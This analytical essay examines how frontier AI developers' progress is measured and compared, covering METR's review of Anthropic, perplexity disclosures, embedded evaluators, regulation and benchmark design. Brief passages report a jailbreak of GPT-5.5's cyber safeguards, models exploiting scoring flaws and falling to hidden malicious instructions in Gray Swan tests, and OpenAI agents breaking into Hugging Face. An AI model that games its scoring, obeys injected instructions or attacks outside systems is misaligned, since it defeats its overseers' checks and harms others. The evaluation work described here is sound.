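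These numbers can be consistent. Suppose staff work takes 60% of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes the other 40%. Making the staff 12 times as fast cuts the total to 0.60 ÷ 12 + 0.40 = 0.45 of the original time, so the project moves only about 2.2 times as fast. But people are also poor judges of their own productivity, and METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research had already doubted a much lower claim, that an earlier model made staff four times as productive.

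METR's figure of 1.9 compares Anthropic's progress with its own past, so it can't show whether Anthropic is improving faster than its rivals. Suppose Anthropic went from gaining 10 points a year on some index to gaining 19, while a rival went from 16 to 20. Anthropic would have accelerated by 90% and the rival by 25%, but the rival would still be improving faster. METR also cautions that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent acceleration look larger.

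Comparison is harder because Anthropic uses its own version of the index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd couldn't get a clear explanation of how it differs from Epoch AI's public version. His best guess was that Anthropic's contains more coding and long autonomous tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on progress in mathematics. Someone who took OpenAI's rate of progress from Epoch AI and Anthropic's from METR would be comparing scores on different tests.

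### When the self-report was too low

METR also checked Anthropic's account of how much AI was speeding up its research. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic said the speedup was significant but that it didn't believe the work was yet going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR, which had also seen the private version, concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

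This was METR's second serious criticism that year. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report on the same subject didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the sample size and question framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had used as part of its evidence.

METR, a knowledgeable outsider, found that Anthropic's careful self-report had understated an important number. That doesn't show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. It invited METR in and supplied the evidence against its own report, and METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. OpenAI's and Google's accounts of how much AI speeds up their research don't appear to have had a comparable public check, so readers can't tell whether those accounts are more or less accurate than Anthropic's.

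METR's own report is also hard to check. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR says the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup could give others "a roadmap" to go faster. He accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check.

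The second reason is a good one for withholding technical details. If a new training method had caused much of the acceleration, publishing it would help every competitor accelerate too. The reason is weaker for summary numbers that show how fast a company is progressing without revealing its methods. OpenAI published such numbers for its base models 17 days later. Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes, strongly suspects that the unredacted report contains similar numbers for Anthropic. He has no inside information, but METR said it had seen data on the strength of Anthropic's base models.

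McCandlish is also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, so he helps decide whether Anthropic has met its threshold for automated research. He also defends withholding much of the evidence about it. METR staff have access closer to what employees have under a separate arrangement, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, but that arrangement also covers only Anthropic.

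### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic published another measure of its own research, the R&D Automation Index. The company estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic disclosed that it had used its own models to make the ratings.

A model that rates its own family's work might give it too much credit or miss mistakes that it would also have made. The likely error, overrating Claude, would make Anthropic look more automated and more alarming than it is, which the company wouldn't necessarily want.

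The February figure is some evidence that the rater did not often mistake human-led work for Claude-led work. Humans led nearly everything that month and the result was below 1%, so the rater made this mistake less than about 1% of the time. If the error rate stayed the same, at least 25 of the 26 points in August were real. That reasoning fails if Anthropic changed the rater between the two months, or if people and Claude had begun to share work in ways that made it harder to tell who was leading. Human raters could check a sample, but outsiders would need the underlying records to do the same.

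Even a perfectly accurate index would cover only Anthropic. The Indian Express quotes OpenAI as saying it was "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028, but that statement can't be converted into a percentage of work that its models lead. One company's percentage could also be higher than another's because it gives its models more of the easy work or counts tasks differently.

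People have used Anthropic's data to make forecasts anyway. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolated from it that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that research would plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. With so little history, the forecast depends heavily on the curve chosen. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches 90% in late 2027, while an S-shaped curve through the same two points gets there around the end of January 2027. Neither forecast covers OpenAI or Google, so readers can't tell whether either company would reach that level sooner.

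### What this does to limits and promises

Pachocki's proposal asks every developer to stop at a point that OpenAI identified from its own models. OpenAI noticed groundbreaking mathematics at a score of about 0.76 and expects something new at around 0.70. A rival with better methods of later training might get the same capabilities from a weaker base model, so a limit at 0.70 would come too late for it, and the limit might come too early for a rival with poor later training. Pachocki admits that nobody could have known in advance which capabilities would appear at which score, even for OpenAI's models.

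Without scores for several developers, no one can tell whom a shared limit would hurt, either. If OpenAI is well ahead, the limit would hurt it the most, because everyone else could catch up while it waited, so proposing the limit would be good evidence of its sincerity. If Anthropic is ahead, OpenAI may be asking its strongest competitor to wait while it catches up. The proposal could be wise in either case, but other developers will reasonably want to know who is ahead before they sign.

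OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause and Anthropic's promise to delay if it has a clear lead both depend on comparing developers' progress toward AGI, but that comparison is missing. The public has perplexity scores for OpenAI's base models, a rate of acceleration for Anthropic and an estimate of how much of Anthropic's research Claude leads. These figures don't show which company is closer to AGI, or by how much.

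Anthropic could even cite OpenAI's improving scores as a reason to doubt that Anthropic has such a lead. Outsiders would find this very hard to dispute because they don't have comparable figures for Anthropic.

Publishing also puts a company at a disadvantage to rivals that stay silent. Pachocki wrote that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Anthropic let METR measure its acceleration and got headlines about speeding up while its chief executive called for a slowdown. A competitor that had accelerated just as much without inviting anyone to measure it would have avoided those headlines.

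Companies might stay silent even if they all want more openness. Suppose there are two developers, and each published figure benefits both by 2 because it helps them agree on sensible safety standards. The developer that publishes it loses 3 because its competitor learns something useful. If both publish, each gains 4 and loses 3, so each is better off by 1. But whatever the other does, a developer does better by 1 if it stays silent, so both stay silent and get nothing. A rule requiring both to publish would leave each better off.

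The real incentives are less bleak, because publishing can also benefit the publisher. OpenAI got praise from researchers who often criticise it. It also proposed a measure it already tracks, using its own test and thresholds taken from its own models. If the industry adopts something similar, OpenAI will have had a large say in the rules.

Anthropic's silence about its own perplexity scores is very hard to interpret. Its stock market listing may be one reason, but the company might also prefer to measure capabilities directly, or consider the numbers too useful to competitors. The scores might also be embarrassing, though outsiders can't tell whether they are poor, which would disappoint investors, or excellent, which might alarm regulators.

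### The case for publishing anyway

The best counterargument is that one developer's scores can be useful without rivals' scores to compare them with. thezvi argues that scores from different companies don't need to be comparable at first, because what matters most is how scores change within one family of models.

He is right about much of the arithmetic. If OpenAI keeps the same test text and the same way of splitting it into tokens, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 is a 16% improvement whether the units are nats per token or bits per byte. If familiarity with the code helps every OpenAI model equally, it doesn't affect the difference between them. A developer that agreed to pause after a given improvement on its own test could therefore keep that promise without knowing anyone else's score.

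Toby Ord, whom thezvi also quotes, worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of OpenAI's measurement method, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Pachocki attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to AI's own contribution. Someone who saw only the graph could easily conclude that AI was already driving most of the progress.

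Outsiders can also learn a lot from a single published number. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, used standard economic models to estimate the effect on research as a whole. Assuming the new code was as good and concise as the old, every model implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with him, but they can debate his assumptions because Anthropic published the number.

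Public data can't fully replace such disclosures. Epoch AI found that progress clearly accelerated on several public measures, seemingly starting when developers released reasoning models in 2024. It warned that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Unlike METR's study, this kind of study can compare companies, but it can't include the internal models that developers use for their own research.

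Someone also has to publish scores first so that other developers can compare theirs. Microsoft's response is some evidence that publishing first encourages others to follow, and Suleyman committed the company to sharing its progress on a common test. Microsoft was an easy case, though, given its close ties to OpenAI. Ajeya Cotra of METR said she hoped other companies would follow.

OpenAI could, with little effort, make it easier for rivals to publish comparable scores. It could publish the average number of bytes per token in its test, so that anyone could convert its scores between per-token and per-byte units, and add a score for one open-weight base model. It could also report its own models' scores on a public text that rivals can use. OpenAI could do all this without revealing any of its code, and rivals would have less reason not to publish their own scores.

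## Who can score every developer on the same terms?

Even if OpenAI made its perplexity figures easier to compare, readers would still depend on each developer to measure its own models. A fairer comparison needs an evaluator that has no model to sell, gets similar access to every developer's models and can publish what it finds.

### The candidates

Seven organisations already score models from several developers. Two are government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). METR, Epoch AI and ARC Prize are nonprofits. Artificial Analysis and Gray Swan, which specialises in AI security, are companies.

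| Evaluator | Access | Money | Coverage | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Some unreleased models, by voluntary agreement | UK government | Several leading developers | Publishes selected results |
| US CAISI | Some unreleased American models, by voluntary agreement, and open-weight Chinese ones | US government | American and Chinese developers | Publishes selected results |
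| METR | Internal records at Anthropic, and part of a training run at OpenAI | Donations, with no payment from developers for evaluations | Several developers, but in very different depth | Writes its own conclusions, but developers can redact |
| Epoch AI | Mostly released models | Grants and contracts, some from developers | Most large developers | Its own |
| ARC Prize | Released models, some of them before launch | Mostly donations | Most large developers | Its own |
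| Artificial Analysis | Released models, some of them before launch | Sells data and research | The widest of the seven | Its own |
| Gray Swan | Mostly released models | Sells security services and funds its public tests itself | At least seven developers | Its own |

Evaluators that cover many developers usually have limited access to each one. Artificial Analysis can test almost any released model because it can buy access, but it can't see internal models or training records. METR has seen far more at Anthropic, but it hasn't had the same access to Anthropic's rivals.

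AISI comes closest to combining the two. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that AISI found GPT-5.5 the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks. The model could also complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. These results suggested that it was about as good at cyberattacks as Claude Mythos Preview, or slightly worse. OpenAI couldn't have made this comparison itself without access to Mythos Preview.

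Developers still decide how much AISI can test. AISI's experts took six hours to find a general jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI couldn't properly test the final version before release. Transformer points out that companies also have no obligation to act on what such institutes find.

Governments don't sell models, but they have their own interests. In September 2025 CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on 19 benchmarks and found the American models ahead. This finding may well have been right, but it was also the one the US government wanted. CAISI's leadership also depends on politicians. Transformer relayed a report that the Commerce Department had chosen Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as CAISI's director and then changed its mind while he was starting the job.

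Gray Swan runs the same tests on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI, Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that, in 25 scenarios that tempted models to exploit flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task, GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Google did much better on hidden malicious instructions, which compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and an Nvidia model 94.3%. These tests measure behaviour, so they don't show which developer is closest to AGI, but a capability tracker could also run the same tests on every developer's models.

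Gray Swan says it controls its own conclusions, but it developed 12 new tests with Nvidia, one of the developers it scores. Nvidia's very poor result is some reassurance that Gray Swan isn't protecting it. Still, a developer that helps write a test learns what it covers before its rivals do.

### OpenAI's money in FrontierMath

The same problem affected FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark that OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create. OpenAI owned the first 300 problems and had the solutions to most of them. Its role became widely known only in January 2025, after it had used the benchmark to promote o3. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Epoch said it had a verbal agreement with OpenAI not to train on the problems, but a developer can benefit without training on them, for example by seeing which areas of mathematics to practise.

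Epoch admitted it should have been more open, then disclosed the funding and who had access to what. It also set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't get. It later kept some Tier 4 problems from OpenAI too, which made it possible to compare GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on problems OpenAI had and hadn't seen.

Epoch's own testing also helped. OpenAI had announced a score of more than 25% for o3 in December 2024, but Epoch measured about 10% for the version released in April 2025. The gap shows why a benchmark's funder shouldn't be the only one to run it. It isn't proof that OpenAI cheated, since OpenAI had used more computing power and a different version of the model, and the two sets of problems weren't identical.

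These changes removed most of the secrecy but not the conflict of interest. OpenAI still had access to problems that its rivals didn't, and Epoch has also taken money from Google DeepMind. If all the large developers paid into a common fund and someone else decided how to spend it, an evaluator would have less reason to please any one of them.

### The dispute over embedded evaluators

Evaluators can study unreleased models only if the developer gives them access. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to take embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as its staff. According to Reuters, Amodei wanted these evaluators to be free to publish their main results "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence" for them too. In a letter signed by more than 200 researchers, evaluators published their own minimum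 conditions, including control over findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared revealing trade secrets. They were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

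Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

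Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business Faculty leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. The evaluators' letter had argued against such commercial ties. If Accenture falls under Anthropic's exception for new firms, Anthropic could be paying a business partner for a report that Anthropic can refuse to approve. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

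OpenAI's answer is hard to reconcile with how it handled an evaluation a few months earlier. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it was at least able to tell readers that OpenAI's communications and legal team "required review and approval of this post". OpenAI may have changed its policy by October.

The worry about trade secrets is reasonable. An evaluator who has seen how OpenAI trains its models could accidentally reveal something useful to Anthropic, just by asking a well-informed question. But the information a company most wants to protect is often what outsiders need to judge its models. For example, the public could use an unreleased model's score to see how fast AI is advancing, but rivals could use it to see how much they have to improve. A company that can remove secrets can therefore also remove unfavorable findings, unless someone else checks each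 redaction.

Evaluators may also hold back without being told to. METR and Redwood Research investigated the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. According to Reuters, they stood by their findings and said OpenAI's feedback hadn't led them to remove anything else important to their conclusions. But they also said their judgement calls in writing and redacting the report were shaped by the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents. Editorial independence doesn't remove this pressure if an evaluator needs to be invited again.

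### What OpenAI agreed to

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce study whether models misbehave and whether developers would notice, while Goodfire studies how models work internally. Their terms differ:

- Apollo has a team of six for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.
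- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. This is narrower than the assessment METR had proposed.
- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests. As Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains, it takes no payment and has editorial control, but OpenAI approves its staff and can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models.
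- Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, although Goodfire will also publish some findings.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said assessors could ask to speak to employees the company hadn't approved in advance.

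Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected to OpenAI influencing what assessors investigate and giving each of them different terms. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the pilots and the choice of assessors but argued that the pilots fell well short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

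That criticism seems right, but some of the terms are better than they sound. Transluce will report what access it requested and what OpenAI declined, so readers will learn more than they can from the blanks in a launch table. OpenAI's board-level safety committee will also get the unredacted findings.

The pilots won't help much with comparing capabilities. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines outside assessments as evaluations that "confirm or provide additional evidence to claims" about safety. All four pilots roughly fit that definition, because they examine OpenAI's models and safeguards but not its competitors'.

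### What if evaluators can serve only one developer at a time?

To prevent leaks, the companies discussed having employees watch embedded evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. OpenAI's November protocols also include "cool off periods".

Such a rule could make comparisons much worse. Suppose one team spends four months at each of four developers, with two months off between visits. It finishes its visits in months 4, 10, 16 and 22. If the developers are equally capable throughout and each gains one point a month on some index, the last one visited will score 18 points higher than the first. The team could correct for this only if it knew how fast each developer had improved over that period.

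Separate teams could visit all four developers at once, but some of the differences between scores would come from the teams. The teams could reduce this problem by following the same written protocol and all testing the same open-weight model. If one team scored that model at 70 and another at 74, readers would know that about four points of any gap between the developers' scores might come from the evaluators.

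The effect depends on whether the rule applies to people or to organisations. If it applies only to people, METR could send different staff to OpenAI and Anthropic, keep their notes apart and combine only the agreed summary figures. In August 2026, METR published its findings from inside OpenAI on the Hugging Face attack, and its staff began work at Anthropic the same month. A rule that covered whole organisations would stop the most experienced evaluators from making comparisons that no one else could.

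### What the rules require

Under existing rules, developers mostly report on themselves. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far they involved outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act takes a broadly similar approach from January 2027. Each developer chooses its own tests, so two companies could obey both laws without using any of the same benchmarks.

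The EU's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools" that reflect the state of the art. The European Commission's AI Office can also demand access to a model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so. This could produce comparable scores for every large developer that sells in Europe. But the AI Office can use this power only in certain cases, such as when a developer's own documents aren't enough to show that it is complying, and the Act doesn't require the office to publish a ranking. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company wrote to comply with these laws, describes only OpenAI's own processes.

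The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that six companies pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary and doesn't specify how the reviews should work, so each company can hire a different evaluator to run different tests.

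In his essay of 30 November, Amodei proposed mandatory testing and audits. Under the plan, as UA.News describes it, government agencies or licensed independent organisations would examine models for biological and cyber risks, loss of control and threats to national security. A regulator could ban the release of models that were too dangerous. Developers would have to assess risks before each training run and before using a model internally, and embedded assessors would check that developers followed the rules, much as bank supervisors do. In June, Amodei had already called for a system like aviation safety, arguing that models should "go through technical testing and auditing" and that the authorities should block unsafe ones.

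This would remove a developer's freedom to avoid being tested. Whether the results would be comparable depends on who does the testing. A single agency could give every model the same test, but developers that could choose among licensed firms would have a reason to choose a lenient one. If five equally competent firms produced scores with random errors of about 3 points, a developer that could pick the most favourable of the five would gain about 3.5 points on average. According to The Decoder, Anthropic proposed in its earlier framework that evaluators be rated and assigned to developers to prevent "evaluator shopping", and it would have barred financial ties between the two. Under that rule, Accenture couldn't be Anthropic's evaluator.

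The auditors would also need oversight. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes this, along with a scale of assurance levels so that readers would know how much confidence an audit deserves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised an earlier OpenAI proposal for giving much more detail on how federal law would override state law than on measurement methods, thresholds or which bodies would do the assessing. A law that requires an audit won't achieve much until somebody settles those details.

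### Harnesses, runs and registration

Most of the ways to tilt a comparison have a fairly simple remedy, but developers can get around each of them.

A common harness stops a developer from giving its own model better tools or memory than a rival's. Developers can still dispute which harness to use, since one that suits Claude may handicap GPT, as OpenAI complained about ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also discusses how the harness changes results. The best solution is probably to publish two scores for every model, one in the common harness and one in a harness supplied by the model's developer, under the same cost limit. The first allows a like-for-like comparison, and the second is better evidence of how capable the model is.

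Publishing every official run removes the advantage of making many official attempts and reporting only the best score. But a developer could still test 27 versions privately on similar questions and submit the best one, so the evaluator also needs questions that the developer can't imitate.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* calls for a ban on withdrawing scores. This would stop developers from hiding a poor score after the fact. It would also give developers with weak models a reason not to enter. Evaluators can avoid this problem for released models, which they can test without asking permission, but not for internal ones.

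Registering tests in advance would stop a developer from choosing benchmarks after it has seen the results. Medicine provides some evidence that this can make a large difference. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, when researchers rarely registered their main outcome in advance, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, after registration had become standard, only two did. Other things also changed, so registration may not explain the whole drop. An AI developer could run a test in an afternoon and register it the next day, which is much harder with a five-year trial. Registration would work best if the outside evaluator chose the tests and kept the questions to itself.

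Reporting standards deal with what readers learn about a test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to write *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist for reports on chemical and biological capabilities. Under the checklist, a report should give the exact model version, the active safeguards, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and the uncertainty in the scores. It should also include whether the developer stated in advance what results would prove its conclusions wrong. If a report can't safely include a detail, the developer should show it to an independent third party and publish that party's statement.

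Applying these rules to launch tables would expose many of the problems with the Astra figures, including the switch between effort settings. The rules would also help when developers run different versions of a benchmark under the same name. McCaslin and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on o3, for which OpenAI replaced the multiple-choice questions in ProtocolQA, a biology benchmark, with open-ended ones. That made the test harder and more realistic, but it also meant nobody could compare o3's score with those of models tested on the original.

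STREAM has two large gaps for this purpose. It measures how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is. It also doesn't require results for rival models, so a developer could get full marks for a report that covers only its own models.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends publishing a confidence interval with almost every score, which would stop people from reading too much into small leads. If one model scored 83% and another 87% on separate sets of questions, each set would need about 600 questions for the gap to be statistically significant. Giving both models the same questions usually lowers that number, which is another reason to have one evaluator test every developer's models.

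### Why a fixed test isn't enough

Even if an evaluator gives every developer the same published test, in the same harness, and reports all the results, developers will still train for that test. Truong, Wang and colleagues prove in *Strategic Evaluation* that when an evaluator can't cover every ability that matters, no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee the best outcome for society, because there could always be an important ability outside the set that developers would neglect.

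Suppose a developer has 100 units of effort to divide between mathematics and medicine, which matter equally. Its score in each subject is 10 times the square root of the effort it spends there. If the published test covers only mathematics, the developer spends all its effort on mathematics and scores 100 in that subject and 0 in medicine, for an average of 50. If it had divided its effort equally, it would have scored about 71 in both. The developer really is better at mathematics, and no one has cheated or leaked a question.

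Truong and colleagues propose picking tasks at random and not telling developers in advance which questions the evaluator has. If a developer thinks mathematics and medicine are equally likely to come up, it does best by dividing its effort equally between them. This works even if the evaluator has no medical questions, as long as the developer doesn't know that. If the developer thinks there is an 80% chance of mathematics, it puts about 94 units of effort into mathematics and 6 into medicine. Its average score is then about 61, compared with 71 for an equal split and 50 for putting everything into mathematics.

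In general, they show that the loss to society is at most

4 × B × TV.

B is the largest possible difference in performance between two models on any task. TV measures how far the developer's expectations about the test are from what actually matters, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. The formula guarantees no loss if the developer's expectations are right. Otherwise, the limit can be far above the actual loss. In the example with an 80% chance of mathematics, B is 100 and TV is 0.3, so the limit is 120 points, while the actual loss is about 10.

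The tasks become less secret as developers see which ones come up. After m tasks from a universe of N, the limit on the loss grows in proportion to m ÷ (m + N). With 400 possible tasks and 20 in each round, that fraction is about 5% after one round and 50% after 20. Using fewer tasks slows this growth but makes the scores noisier. The evaluator can do better by finding out what it has missed, for instance from reports of failures in real use, and adding tasks to cover it. The faster it does this, the more tasks it can safely reveal.

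Truong and colleagues tested these ideas in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions. The simulated evaluator knew about only four of eight skills. The loss kept growing over 200 rounds without corrections, but rose at first and then fell when corrections were made. Revealing many tasks and updating slowly was the worst combination, and they say many benchmarks do this by default.

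The theorem about fixed tests describes a worst case. If training on mathematics also makes an AI model better at medicine, a fixed test may do little harm. The random method also depends on what developers believe, which an evaluator can't easily measure. The theoretical model includes only one developer, so it doesn't directly cover a comparison between rivals. An evaluator comparing rivals would have to give them all the same random tasks at about the same time, or a lucky draw could decide who came first.

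### A private test that everyone shares

Random selection works only if the questions stay secret, but secrecy makes it harder for the public to trust the results. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues suggest keeping the questions private while publishing what the test is meant to measure, how it is scored and the evidence that it is valid. As an example of what happens without secrecy, they cite GPT-4 solving all ten of a set of older programming problems from one website and none of ten recent ones.

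Truong and colleagues compare several existing tests. Stanford's HELM publishes nearly everything, so developers can train on it. Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards keep both the questions and much of the design private, so outsiders have to trust Scale. That trust is hard to give because Scale sells training data to developers and Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025. The face-recognition tests run by NIST, the US standards agency, come closer to what Truong and colleagues want. NIST tests every company's software on the same hidden data, publishes the results, and often keeps the data secret afterwards.

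Companies send their face-recognition software to NIST, so the test data never leaves NIST. But an evaluator that tests a large AI model such as Claude or GPT usually has to reveal its questions to the developer. The evaluator could retire each question after one use, which is expensive, or run the model on secure computers that neither side fully controls.

ISED recommends that impartial third parties, including government institutes, hold private test data. AISI or the EU's AI Office could hold it, and specialists such as METR or Epoch AI could write new questions. Developers would then lose most of their control over which benchmarks and harness are used and which run is reported. A developer that feared the result could still keep its best model out of the test, unless a law required it to submit internal models too.
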